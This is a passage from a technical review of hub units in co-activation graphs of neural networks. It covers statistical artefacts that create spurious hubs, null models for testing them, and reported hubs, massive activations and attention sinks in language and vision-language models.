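Over 10,000 tokens, a unit that is active on half of them and an independent unit that is active on two per cent are active together about 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 100 times. Two of the rarer units, if also independent of each other, are active together about 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 4 times. If a link requires at least 50 joint activations, then in a layer with one such frequent unit and 500 rare ones, the frequent unit would have 500 links and each rare unit would have one, purely by chance.

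In the simulations that Hütt and colleagues review, nodes with many physical connections were also more active than nodes with few. A raw count of co-activation links would then correctly identify the well-connected nodes, but partly because they are more active. A high count alone is not enough to distinguish a well-connected node from a very active node with few connections.

Measures that correct for base rates can fix this problem, but they have biases too. The phi coefficient from the previous section is about zero for both of the chance pairs above. However, its maximum depends on how closely the two units' firing rates match. If the two-per-cent unit fires only when the half-active unit does, phi is only 0.14. With a cutoff of 0.3, the half-active unit could never be linked to a unit that rare, however closely they were related.

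Dividing the joint count by its expected value, npq, removes that ceiling but makes the ratio unstable for units that rarely fire. Two units that each fire on ten of the 10,000 tokens are expected to coincide 0.01 times by chance, so a single accidental coincidence gives a ratio of 100. Requiring a minimum number of joint activations, or testing each count against its chance distribution, guards against this.

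### A few extreme tokens

A single extreme observation can dominate a Pearson correlation even over a fairly long text. Take two unrelated signals with mean 0 and variance 1 over n = 256 tokens, and set both to M = 50 on the same token. That token adds about M² to the sum of products and to each sum of squares. The ordinary tokens add roughly nothing to the former and about n to each of the latter, so

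r ≈ M²/(M² + n) = 2,500/2,756 ≈ 0.91

A much smaller shared value is enough to cross a typical cutoff. With 256 tokens, a value of about 10.5 gives a correlation of 0.3.

If a group of units shares one extreme token, every member gains links to all the others. A unit needs several such tokens to have more links than the rest. Suppose there are four groups of twenty units, each group with its own extreme token, and one more unit that reaches 50 on all four tokens. This unit correlates at about 0.47 with all eighty others, while units from different groups hardly correlate. At a cutoff of 0.4, it has eighty links and the others have twenty each. Its links are spread evenly over four communities, as a connector hub's would be, but this pattern comes entirely from four tokens out of 256.

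Rank correlation nearly eliminates the effect. A shared top rank contributes only about 3/n to the correlation, or 0.01 here, whether the value is 5 or 5,000. Dropping the extreme tokens and recomputing the graph also works, and it shows which links depended on them. If the extreme values affect later layers, the researcher still has to find out what those tokens do. A later section covers this for actual language models. Rank correlation does not remove the effect of a shared signal, because a signal that moves many units also moves their ranks.

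### Hubness in nearest-neighbour graphs

Graphs that link each unit to its strongest neighbours, like those of Winnicki and colleagues, can also have hubs simply because the data have many dimensions. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) showed in *Hubs in Space* that a few points in such data tend to appear in many more nearest-neighbour lists than the others do, an effect they call hubness.

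Nₖ(x) is the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Its average is always k, because every point has exactly k nearest neighbours, but its skewness can change with the number of dimensions. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cubed standard deviation, and it is zero for a symmetric distribution. In one experiment, 10,000 points were generated with independent, normally distributed coordinates, and each point's five nearest neighbours were found by straight-line distance. The skewness was 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.1 in twenty and 19.2 in a hundred, where the points with the highest counts were among the five nearest neighbours of hundreds of others.

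This happens because points near the centre are, on average, closer to all the others. In d dimensions, the squared distance between a random point and a point at distance r from the centre averages r² + d. In 100 dimensions, a typical point lies about 10 from the centre and therefore about √200 = 14.1 from the others. A point two standard deviations closer to the centre, at 8.6, is only about 13.2 from the others. The distances from any one point have a standard deviation of just 0.9, so the central point has an advantage of about one standard deviation on every other point's list of nearest neighbours. In three dimensions this advantage hardly matters, because 10,000 points are packed so closely that each has neighbours right beside it, and only local position determines which points are on its list.

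Radovanović and colleagues discuss an earlier theorem that gives a condition for hubness. For three independent points X, Y and Z, β is the correlation between one coordinate's contribution to the distance from X to Y and its contribution to the distance from X to Z. If β is zero, no position is favoured, and the number of points that have a given point as their nearest neighbour follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. If β is positive and the number of dimensions is large relative to the number of points, most points are the nearest neighbour of no other point, and a few are the nearest neighbour of very many. For normally distributed coordinates and squared distance, β is 1/4.

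In a network, each unit can be treated as a point and each token as a dimension. A layer of 768 coordinates recorded over 1,024 tokens then has more dimensions than points. Whether hubness follows depends on the measure of association. Pearson correlation in effect centres each unit's record and rescales it to the same length, so no unit in a set of unrelated ones is more central than another. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that rescaling reduced the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37 at the highest dimension in its tests on normally distributed points.

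A shared signal produces hubs even with Pearson correlation. In the first example, each of the nine weaker units correlates at 0.45 with the follower and at 0.25 with the rest, so the follower is the nearest neighbour of all nine. Cosine similarity on activations that haven't been mean-centred has a related flaw. For two independent units it is roughly bᵢbⱼ, where b is a unit's mean activation divided by its root-mean-square activation, which has the same form as the shared-signal formula. A unit with a nearly constant positive activation has b close to 1, so it has high similarity to many others even though it carries almost no information about the input.

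Hubs of this sort can also appear to bridge parts of a network. In nearest-neighbour graphs of independent, uniformly distributed points, Radovanović and colleagues found that the rank correlation between degree and betweenness rose from 0.31 in three dimensions to 0.65 in a hundred. High betweenness therefore does not independently confirm that a hub connects separate parts of a network.

They also state that hubness does not occur in graphs that link all points within a fixed distance. A fixed correlation cutoff can still give a unit many links without integration, as it did when the follower gained its nine links. In nearest-neighbour graphs, a researcher can at least check how unevenly points appear on the neighbour lists. *GICDM* (2026) describes two measures besides skewness: how often the top one per cent of points appear relative to the average, and the share of points that appear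 on no list. *scikit-hubness* (2019) is software for measuring and reducing hubness. Researchers still need to check the cause, because not all such hubs come from geometry. The title of *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) attributes the paper's hubs to frequent tokens.

### The choice of coordinates and cutoff

The follower's nine links can also come from a change of coordinates alone. Ten uncorrelated signals, one with variance 8.26 and nine with variance 1, have no links. A rotation replaces the original coordinates with weighted sums of them, keeps all lengths and angles, and can be undone exactly. One rotation of these signals produces ten coordinates with correlations of 0.45 and 0.25, the same values as in the first example. The rotated coordinates contain the same information as the original signals, but one of them is now a hub with nine links.

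Rotating any layer's activations onto their principal components removes all its links, because principal components are uncorrelated by construction. Whether a layer has hubs therefore depends on the coordinates used to describe it, and a researcher needs a reason to prefer those coordinates.

There is reason to treat individual ReLU neurons as meaningful units, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately and rotating its inputs would change the computation. The reason is weaker for residual-stream coordinates, the units that Zheng and colleagues and He and colleagues study. Layers read from and write to the residual stream through weight matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged, except where a normalisation step treats coordinates individually. Training may still give some coordinates a special role, but that has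 to be demonstrated.

One check is to apply several random rotations to the layer's activations, rebuild the graph each time, and compare the largest degrees with those in the original graph. If the rotated graphs have hubs of similar size, the original hubs reflect how variance is distributed in the layer, not anything particular to the original coordinates.

A cutoff can exaggerate the differences between units as well as change their ranking. In the ten-unit example, the follower's correlations sum to 4.05 and those of each other unit sum to 2.45, a ratio of 1.65. With a cutoff of 0.4, the follower has nine links and each other unit has one, a ratio of nine.

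Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, studied this kind of amplification in a model where all nodes are statistically identical. Each pair of nodes has a normally distributed strength, two strengths correlate at ρ if they share a node, and a link forms if the strength exceeds a threshold t. An equivalent formula for the strength is

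Xᵢⱼ = √ρ (Zᵢ + Zⱼ) + √(1 − 2ρ) Yᵢⱼ

where Zᵢ is a random value for node i and Yᵢⱼ is random noise for the pair. With 100,000 nodes, an average degree of 100 and ρ = 0.25, a node with Z = 0 expects about 18 links. A node with Z = 2, which about one node in forty exceeds, expects about 790. For large ρ, Cantwell and colleagues found degree distributions that one could easily mistake for power laws.

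They caution that the model does not directly apply to correlation matrices, because it ignores the constraints that correlations place on one another. Thresholding is also not the only source of unequal degrees. Masuda and colleagues report that in some empirical data, summed correlations are unevenly distributed even without a cutoff, although the upper tail is thinner than in typical networks. A hub that keeps its rank over a wide range of cutoffs and in the summed correlations is not a product of one threshold, but it may still be a follower.

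### Null models that can test for hubs

A null model tests for hubs by estimating how many links the best-connected unit would have if the data lacked some property. A model that preserves every unit's degree cannot do this, because the best-connected unit has the same number of links in every randomised graph.

The same limit applies to versions for weighted graphs. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) preserves each unit's summed correlations on average. *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks* (2011) preserves degrees, weights and strengths, under the null hypothesis that these account for the network's other properties. Masuda and colleagues point out that ordinary link-rewiring also produces few triangles, whereas correlation graphs built from even random recordings contain many, so almost any correlation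 graph would look unusually clustered compared with rewired graphs.

A fully random graph with the same number of links lets degrees vary, but it is too weak a baseline. It has no shared signals, frequently active units or constraints among correlations, so a hub produced by any of these would look significant. It is better to shuffle the activations and rebuild the graph by the original procedure. The explanations this can test depend on what the shuffle preserves.

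| Randomisation | What it preserves | Causes of hubs it can reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Rewire links, keep all degrees | Every degree | All of them, so it cannot test for hubs |
| Shuffle each unit's values over all tokens | Each unit's set of values | Differences in firing rate |
| Shift each unit's record by a random amount | The values and nearly all of their order | Firing rate and slow variation |
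| Shuffle each unit's values within token types | The values for each type | Firing rate and differences between types |
| Generate random matrices with the same mean and variance of correlations | The overall level and spread of correlation | General correlation that favours no particular unit |

Shuffling each unit's values independently controls for firing rate. The half-active unit still meets each rare unit about 100 times after the shuffle, so it is a hub in the null graphs too, and its degree correctly doesn't count as unusual. However, the follower would pass this test because the shuffle destroys the shared signal. The unit with four extreme tokens would also pass, because its extreme values would no longer coincide with those of the other units.

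Units whose activations change slowly can gain links by chance. If some units change value only every 16 tokens, a text of 256 tokens contains only 16 separate observations of them, and about a quarter of unrelated pairs among them would correlate beyond ±0.3 by chance. These slow units would collect links from one another while faster ones would not. Shuffling each unit's values independently breaks up the slow variation, so the chance links look real by comparison. A method that Masuda and colleagues describe avoids this by joining the two ends of each unit's record into a ring and rotating each ring by a random amount. This keeps the order within each unit but breaks the alignment between units.

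To test a suspected driver, the shuffle should leave it in place. If the follower's signal is the difference between image and text tokens, shuffling each unit's values separately within the image tokens and within the text tokens preserves that difference. The follower then has about nine links in the null graphs as well, which identifies the difference as the cause. Links that depend on an extreme token can be tested the same way, by leaving that token in place and shuffling the others. This approach can't rule out drivers that nobody has thought of.

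In the Hirschberger-Qi-Steuer model, the last option in the table, every pair has the same expected correlation. The model can therefore be used to test whether degrees are more uneven than the general level of correlation would produce, although a follower would pass this test. *Constructing networks by filtering correlation matrices* (2019) compared it with a white-noise model and a strength-preserving model, and the selection procedure mostly returned the strength-preserving one. That model may describe the data better, but it is the wrong one for testing whether hubs exist.

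Researchers should compare a unit's link count with the largest count in each shuffled graph, because testing all 5,120 units in a layer separately at the one per cent level would yield about 51 false hubs. The rule for drawing links also affects how large chance hubs become. If a researcher keeps the strongest one per cent of links among 768 unrelated units, the average unit has about 8 links and the best-connected unit typically has around 18.

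Nearest-neighbour graphs need extra care because shuffling can increase hubness. Radovanović and colleagues shuffled the values of each attribute among the points of 50 real data sets. The skewness rose in most of the high-dimensional sets, in one case from 0.83 to 5.49, because shuffling removed redundancy among the attributes and so raised the effective number of dimensions. The equivalent for a co-activation graph would be to swap values between units within each token. A real hub could have fewer links than the hubs in such a null model just because the shuffled data have more effective dimensions than the recordings.

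## Hubs reported in trained networks

Researchers have built co-activation graphs for image classifiers, a simulated taxi driver, language models, and models that take images and text together. The earliest studies focused mostly on communities and measured each unit's centrality as a second step. Later studies looked for hubs directly, and two report that largely the same units are hubs across inputs.

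### Image classifiers

Horta and Mileo (2019), in *Towards explaining deep neural networks through graph analysis*, introduced the co-activation graph with two experiments on image classifiers. They used it to find which classes the network treats as similar and which hidden units are most important for predicting each class.

Horta and colleagues then applied the method to three networks. They trained two small ones from scratch, one on handwritten digits and one on pictures of clothes. The third was MobileNetV2, a much deeper network that correctly labels 94 per cent of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. The graphs include the output classes and link units whose rank correlation exceeds 0.3.

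The communities mostly grouped classes that look alike to people. In the clothes graph, T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts formed one community, trousers and dresses a second, and sandals, trainers, ankle boots and bags a third. At a coarser setting, the first two merged. For MobileNetV2, all ten runs of the community algorithm gave the same division of animals and vehicles.

The graph is also somewhat related to the networks' mistakes. In the doctoral thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis*, Horta (2023) compared how much two classes overlap in the graph with how often the network confuses them. The rank correlation was 0.50 for digits and 0.66 for clothes. These values are fairly rough because ten classes give only 45 pairs to compare.

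Units can have these links without working together. Suppose two MobileNetV2 units both respond more to vehicles than to animals, by two standard deviations, but vary independently within each group. Four of the ten classes are vehicles, so the variance between the groups is 0.4 × 0.6 × 2² = 0.96, and the variance within them is 1. The two units then correlate at 0.96/1.96 = 0.49, and their rank correlation is about the same. At a cutoff of 0.3, all units with this preference would be linked to each other. A good classifier should have many such units, and a unit's degree may mainly reflect how sharply it separates the broad groups.

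Horta and colleagues tested whether central units matter by removing units one at a time, starting with either the most or the least central, and tracking accuracy. When they ranked units by PageRank, all three networks lost accuracy quickly if they removed the top units first and stayed stable for longer if they removed the bottom units first. Weighted degree predicted importance only in MobileNetV2. The order of removal made little difference in the digit classifier, and the clothes classifier lost accuracy faster when they removed low-degree units first.

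This is odd because link count and PageRank are closely related in an undirected graph. They can still rank units differently when the graph contains a large group of interlinked units. For example, a graph might have fifty units that are all linked to one another, plus a separate unit with nine neighbours that are not linked to one another. One link joins one of these neighbours to the large group. Each group member has at least 49 links and the separate unit has nine, but with the usual damping factor of 0.85, the separate unit's PageRank is nearly four times that of a typical group member because each member divides its score among so many neighbours.

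If the high-degree units in the clothes classifier were near-copies of one another, the network could lose several of them with little harm, and degree would be a poor guide to importance. But when Horta and colleagues drew the clothes graph, the units with high PageRank appeared to lie in its dense regions, which counts against this explanation. Horta and colleagues describe the role of central units as an open challenge.

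### Text classifiers and a simulated taxi

In *Adapting Graph-Based Analysis for Knowledge Extraction from Transformer Models* (2025), Weil, Horta and colleagues built the same kind of graph from the hidden units of two text classifiers, a transformer of their own design and the pre-trained BERT. They again found that the networks confuse similar classes more often. This extends the result about classes to a new architecture but gives no evidence about whether hubs have a special role.

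In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Gross and Spieker focus mainly on central units. They studied a network trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards and penalties, to drive a simulated taxi without running out of fuel. They used a model checker, a program that works through all the situations a system can reach, to list the states relevant to completing one job and those relevant to completing two. They then built a graph from each list and ranked the units by PageRank.

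The 50 highest-ranked units differed between the two graphs, but the communities overlapped by about 97 per cent. The top unit was in the first hidden layer for one job and in the third for two jobs. A second comparison separated critical states, where the network's scores for its best and worst actions differ widely, from the rest. The top unit was in layer 3 for ordinary states and layer 4 for critical ones, while the communities overlapped by 93 per cent.

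The samples are too small to establish that the central units change with the task. The one-job graph is based on 12 states and the two-job graph on 206. With 12 independent observations, about a third of all unrelated pairs correlate beyond ±0.3 by chance, so noise alone could change the rankings. The states are also not independent. The first job always has the same pick-up point and destination, so the 12 states are probably successive points on one route, and any two units that follow the falling fuel level would correlate strongly. The comparison with critical states has a similar problem because there are only 22 of them.

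The ranking of the input features is easier to check. The passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs ranked highest for finishing two jobs. When Gross and Spieker cut the connections from these inputs, the probability of finishing both jobs fell from 1 to 0.25. The drop confirms that the inputs matter, but a taxi without access to the passenger's destination would be expected to fail.

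### Language models

Zheng and colleagues built graphs for nine language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The quantity that their probes predicted from these graphs is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

PPL = exp[−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

where t is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading those before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model did as well, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among 20 tokens.

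The Pythia-160M results described in the first section also hold for other small models. In GPT-2, a linear probe on the correlations explained 85 per cent of the variance in perplexity, compared with 40 per cent for a probe on the activations. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figures were 86 and 42 per cent. Middle layers gave the best predictions. A sparser version of the method also worked on the larger models, with a best result above 91 per cent.

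Text length may account for part of this. The longest texts were four times as long as the shortest, and language models usually predict later tokens better because they have more context. Length also affects the graph, because correlations caused by a single extreme token or by chance shrink as texts get longer. The extreme token in the previous section, which produced a correlation of 0.91 over 256 tokens, would produce only 2,500/3,524 = 0.71 over 1,024. A probe could therefore infer length from the graph and use it without detecting anything about how units interact. Training another probe on length alone would show how much length contributes.

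Zheng and colleagues looked for recurring hubs in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Nearly 40 of the top 50 units in each model's averaged graph were also hubs in every individual graph. The researchers call these units a default network, by analogy with a pattern of connections in the human brain that persists across tasks.

The paper's main text gives the inputs for this result as OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives them as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. It is unclear which was used. Exam questions share a layout and many tokens, which could keep the same units at the top, so stability over thousands of varied web texts would be a stronger finding.

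Chance can't explain the result on either data set. If the 50 units in Qwen2.5-0.5B were chosen at random in each graph, the probability of a given unit being among them in all ten graphs would be below one in a trillion.

Other results from the same study suggest that much of the graph stays fixed across subjects, though some of it varies. Zheng and colleagues used questions from a harder version of MMLU to compute an average graph for each of ten subjects in Qwen2.5-0.5B. All pairs of these graphs correlated above 0.9. The graphs for mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with one another and below 0.95 with the one for law. Averaging over many questions removes noise and features specific to single texts, so graphs of individual texts are probably less alike than these averages.

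Zheng and colleagues also compared graphs from different stages of training. They trained encoders to match graphs that two versions of a model produced from the same text, with 0.5 as a chance score and 1 as a perfect one. As Pythia-160M trained for another 16,000 steps, the score stayed above 0.96 at every version they tested. This does not show that the same units remained hubs, because the encoders can match graphs using the information they contain about the text. Graphs from GPT-2 and Pythia scored 0.92, even though the two models were trained separately and their coordinates have no natural correspondence.

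### Models that combine images and text

He and colleagues looked for recurring hubs in three vision-language models, InternVL3-1B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used 4,634 image-question pairs, all about recognising one of six sports.

Hubs of the joint graph, which covers both image and text tokens, recurred substantially more often than the units with the largest activations or the hubs of the image-only and text-only graphs. They recurred most often in the middle layers. He and colleagues present these comparisons as charts and do not give the recurrence rates in the text, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

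The comparison with activation size suggests that the recurring hubs are not just the units with the largest values, but the two groups could still overlap heavily.

The joint graph's advantage over the single-modality graphs may come partly from the difference between image and text tokens. This difference can act as a shared signal in the joint graph for every sample, but it is absent from the other two graphs. Units that follow it closely would repeatedly be hubs of the joint graph, whether or not they combine information from the image and the question. The joint graph also uses more tokens, so its correlations are less noisy. A question about a sport may be only a few words long, which leaves the text graph with little data.

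One could test this explanation by removing the average difference between image and text tokens before computing the correlations. If the joint hubs then recurred no more often than the others, their stability would come mainly from that difference.

The peak in the middle layers is also hard to interpret. He and colleagues note that it broadly coincides with the depth where image and text tokens are most strongly coupled, as measured by the correlation between their vectors. But they also describe this coupling as growing with depth, which would put its maximum nearer the last layer.

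The five hubs that He and colleagues chose to alter individually in Qwen2.5-VL-3B were in layer 0, at the start of the language model. The image and question have had little or no chance to mix there, so many of these hubs' links probably come from patterns already present in the inputs.

### A digit classifier that is not scale-free

In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) examined the overall shape of the graph instead of selecting a fixed number or share of units as hubs. Their network classifies handwritten digits and has ten hidden layers of 784 units, one per image pixel. They compared a plain version with one in which a fixed rule adjusts each unit's output according to the input at neighbouring positions. The rule is adapted from the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off depending on their neighbours.

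The researchers correlated the active hidden units over 1,000 test images, then linked pairs of units one by one, starting with the most positively correlated pair. After each step they measured the largest set of units joined by chains of links. In a graph with random links, this set covers half the units once they average about 1.4 links each. To reach half, the plain network needed 1.7 to 2.1 links per unit, and the network with the local rule needed 4.2 to 6.0.

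The network with the local rule needed more links because most of its strongest correlations were between neighbours. About 70 per cent of its pairs with correlations above 0.5 were within two pixels of each other, compared with 2 per cent in the plain network. Early links therefore mostly joined units that already belonged to the same region. The average unit had about 28 partners with correlations above 0.5, compared with about 3 in the plain network. But the graph resembled a regular lattice, where every unit has a similar set of local neighbours.

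Neither graph was scale-free, so a trained network can classify digits well without a scale-free co-activation graph, though it could still have hubs. The evidence for the plain network is limited because only 7 to 10 per cent of its hidden units, at most about 780, still responded to the input by the end of training. The shape of a distribution's upper tail is hard to establish from so few units.

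In a control experiment, Cohen and Gilmore replaced the Game of Life rule with a blur of the input, and the graph showed the same late joining and neighbourhood pattern. An average of 28 strong partners per unit can therefore arise largely because nearby units receive similar input from the image. A high link count in this network results from the layout and doesn't require a unit to have a special role.

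### What a stable hub set shows

The same units recur as hubs across inputs, so hubs are not accidents of noisy correlations in single texts. The recurrence suggests that hubs depend on something fixed in the trained model. They could have a constant role, such as collecting information that every text requires, but they could just as well be units with a statistical peculiarity, since the weights that produce it are the same for every input.

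The follower in the previous section's ten-unit example shows that perfect recurrence can arise easily. Its correlations sum to 4.05, against 2.45 for each other unit. Over 256 independent tokens, sampling error would typically change such a sum by only about 0.5, even if all nine errors had the same sign. The follower would therefore rank first in practically every text, although it receives nothing from the other nine units. This requires only that the shared signal vary within each text, for example between punctuation and words or between the first token and the rest.

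Researchers could help separate the two explanations by running a language model on random strings of tokens. These strings keep the differences between individual tokens but have no sentences, arguments or topics, so they contain little to integrate. If the same 40 units remained hubs, their links would not depend on combining the content of a text. If many of them dropped out, it would be more plausible that they have a standing role in processing connected language, although random strings are unusual inputs and may disturb the activations in other ways.

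It is also useful to compare the trained model with an untrained copy, because hubs that exist before training would point to the architecture or the inputs. Cohen and Gilmore saw a similar effect when they measured how closely hidden units at the same position agree between separately initialised networks. Under one alternative rule, agreement in the deep layers was 0.95 after training but already 0.91 before it, so the architecture had imposed nearly all of it.

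It is harder to test whether hubs recur across separate training runs because unit numbers have no fixed meaning. In the plain digit classifier, units at the same position in different runs hardly correlated, even though the networks' overall representations were similar. A hub at unit 62 in one run could correspond to unit 415 in the next, or to a mixture of several units, so researchers would have to match hubs by how they respond to inputs. If every run produced hubs with similar responses, training would seem to favour that kind of unit, though not necessarily because it integrates anything.

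Selecting units by recurrence also favours units that vary on every input. It can miss units such as the car detector in InceptionV1, which combines its sources only when particular features occur together.

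## Outlier and almost always active units among the hubs

In transformers, some residual-stream coordinates reach values a thousand times larger than typical, and some sparse-autoencoder features fire on a tenth or even half of all tokens. These are the same few units on nearly every text, so any that count as hubs on one text are likely to count as hubs on another. Many of them appear to work as biases or scaling signals. A model can depend heavily on such a unit even if the unit doesn't combine information from other units.

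### Outlier coordinates and massive activations

Researchers knew of these coordinates before they could explain them. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) called them "rogue dimensions" in the title of *All Bark and No Bite*, which argues that they obscure the quality of a model's representations. Dettmers and colleagues (2022) identified them in large language models while working on 8-bit arithmetic, where they cause rounding errors. Eight bits allow 256 levels. If one coordinate reaches 1,000, levels spread evenly between −1,000 and 1,000 are about 8 apart, and every value near 1 rounds to zero.

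*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) named the most extreme activation values "massive activations" and linked them to particular tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, they first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 on, most attention goes to the two tokens where they occur. According to *House of Cards* (2024), they occur in a few fixed coordinates, and at the start of the text or at delimiters, depending on the model.

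Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these spikes arise and disappear in Llama and Qwen models. They count each layer as two blocks, attention and an MLP. One or two early blocks add huge values to a few coordinates of certain tokens. Later blocks typically add a hundredth or a thousandth as much to those coordinates, so the spikes persist until blocks near the end cancel them by adding similar values with the opposite sign. In Qwen2.5-7B the spikes last from about block 10 to block 54 of 56, and in Qwen2.5-14B from block 10 to block 90 of 96. These two models therefore have spikes in the middle layers where Zheng and colleagues zeroed hubs.

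The spikes come mainly from an MLP that multiplies two linear functions of its input together. One of the two first passes through a gate function, which hardly changes it for the tokens in question. The product is therefore quadratic, and for a spike coordinate k it reduces to approximately

outputₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

where h is the token's normalised vector, s is a fixed direction of length 1 and λₖ is a large constant. All the spike coordinates share nearly the same s, so they rise together in almost fixed ratios. If λ is 300 for one coordinate and 100 for another, the first value is three times the second on every token that spikes. Squaring also makes the effect selective. A token whose vector has a cosine of 0.1 with s gets a hundredth of the output that a perfectly aligned token gets.

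The first token of a text aligns with s almost regardless of which token it is. It can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns it towards s. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary token first, 98.4 per cent of the tokens produced spikes in the two Qwen2.5 models, and more than 99 per cent did in the Llama models. Full stops and newlines can also spike, because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

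Researchers still dispute exactly what triggers the activation spikes. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the basis of an earlier 2026 explanation holds for only a few models. It finds instead that a single coordinate of the responsible MLP's input controls the spikes, which appear once that coordinate passes a certain value.

### Attention to the first token

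Spikes help to create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention in many heads regardless of their meaning. They do this through a normalisation step called RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by its root-mean-square value before each block, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the others. For example, if a vector has 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama 2 7B, with one at 1,000 and the rest near 1, normalisation reduces the spike to about 64 and the rest to about 0.06. This removes nearly everything that distinguished the token from other spike tokens. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between spike tokens approaches 1 after the spikes appear.

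An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token so far. The first token's key is nearly the same in every text, so training can give a head queries that match it by default. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) says these keys act as biases. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also attributes sinks to the first token's direction, which is nearly constant after the spikes appear. Its method for countering this makes attention more balanced but does not fully remove the sink.

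*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sink's value vector, the content that attention copies, is small. A head that attends to the sink therefore gets little from it. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head that puts 0.9 on the sink has only 0.1 left for all the other tokens. The sink thus reduces a head's output when the head has little to contribute.

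Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that a model does not need spikes for this. They trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. The standard version had a largest activation of 3,818, sinks in 46 per cent of heads, and a perplexity of 10.1. A version with normalisation arranged differently had a largest activation of 92, sinks in 42 per cent of heads, and a perplexity of 10.0. Another version had a learned gate on the attention output, which can reduce a head's output directly. Its largest activation was 202, only 4.5 per cent of its heads had sinks, and its perplexity was also 10.0.

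Qiu and colleagues note that clipping spikes after training, when the model has already learned to use them, severely degrades performance, often to near-random output. This damage does not show that the spiking units integrate information, because a spike has almost the same value whatever the text is about and so can carry almost no information about it.

Replacing a spike with the coordinate's average over all tokens removes nearly as much of it as zeroing does, since a value of 4,000 on one token in 1,024 adds only about 4 to the average. A better test replaces the spike with the coordinate's average over first tokens only. If the coordinate is just a bias, the model should then work almost as well as before.

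### Coordinates that are large on most tokens

Other coordinates are large on most tokens, though usually less extreme. Qiu and colleagues call them residual sinks. Gated attention leaves Qwen3-Next with no prominent massive activations, and none of its activations exceeds 38.5, but coordinate 1572 still stands out from all the others across tokens. The open-weight model GPT-OSS also has residual sinks, although a built-in bias in its attention eliminates massive activations and attention sinks on real tokens.

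Qiu and colleagues argue that these coordinates mainly rescale the others. RMSNorm multiplies each normalised coordinate by a learned weight, which can be as low as 0.006 for outlier coordinates, compared with an average of about 1. If one coordinate out of 4,096 is 64 and the rest are near 1, its square roughly equals the sum of all the other squares, so normalisation reduces the others to about 0.71. The outlier becomes 45, and a weight of 0.006 then reduces it to 0.27. Setting the outlier to zero would make every other normalised coordinate 41 per cent larger, which could disrupt all the later layers even if the outlier's value were constant.

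Training experiments support this interpretation. Qiu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, in which the largest activation was about 2,800 and the final loss was 1.957. When they added a learned gate after each normalisation step, which let the model rescale its activations without relying on outliers, the largest activation fell to 430 and the loss to 1.951.

It is less clear how much this rescaling matters. Both studies also replaced normalisation with a function called DynamicTanh, which treats every coordinate separately, so no coordinate can rescale the rest. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw no drop in quality. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the loss rose by 0.259, which corresponds to about 30 per cent higher perplexity. However, that model converged only at a low learning rate, while the baseline had trained at a rate more than eight times as high,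 which may account for part of the gap.

In the last layer, some outliers have a more specific function. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found between 4 and 38 coordinates in each of eight language models whose typical size is among the top one per cent of all values in that layer. Zeroing all 38 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model cut its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 per cent.

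The Qwen model predicted 11,233 different tokens over the 50,000 test texts without its outliers, and 8,171 with them. When the researchers kept only the 36 outliers of Pythia-12B, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the texts. The outliers evidently push the models towards common words, and the other coordinates can outweigh them when a rarer word fits better. The outliers therefore act much like a bias, but not a constant one. Some of them vary with how common the predicted word is, so they may carry some information about the context.

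OPT-13B and Gemma-9B are exceptions to this pattern. They lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy without their outliers, so large values alone do not make a coordinate important. Most last-layer outliers are not outliers in earlier layers, so their role may not extend to hubs in the middle of a model.

### Dense sparse-autoencoder features

Sparse-autoencoder features are meant to fire rarely, but some are dense, meaning they fire on more than a tenth of tokens. These features overlap with many others by chance alone, as an earlier section showed. Researchers have disagreed about whether dense features reflect anything in the language model.

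One reason to regard almost always active units as artefacts is that an autoencoder can produce them when its settings allow too many active features. If the number of features allowed per token, k, is close to the layer's width, the autoencoder can reconstruct activations well by learning the k directions with the most variance and using them all the time. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found such solutions in GPT-2 small, whose layers have 768 coordinates. They began to appear at around k = 256 and were common at k = 512, where ablating single features no longer had narrow effects. The features also seemed less interpretable, though this was an informal impression.

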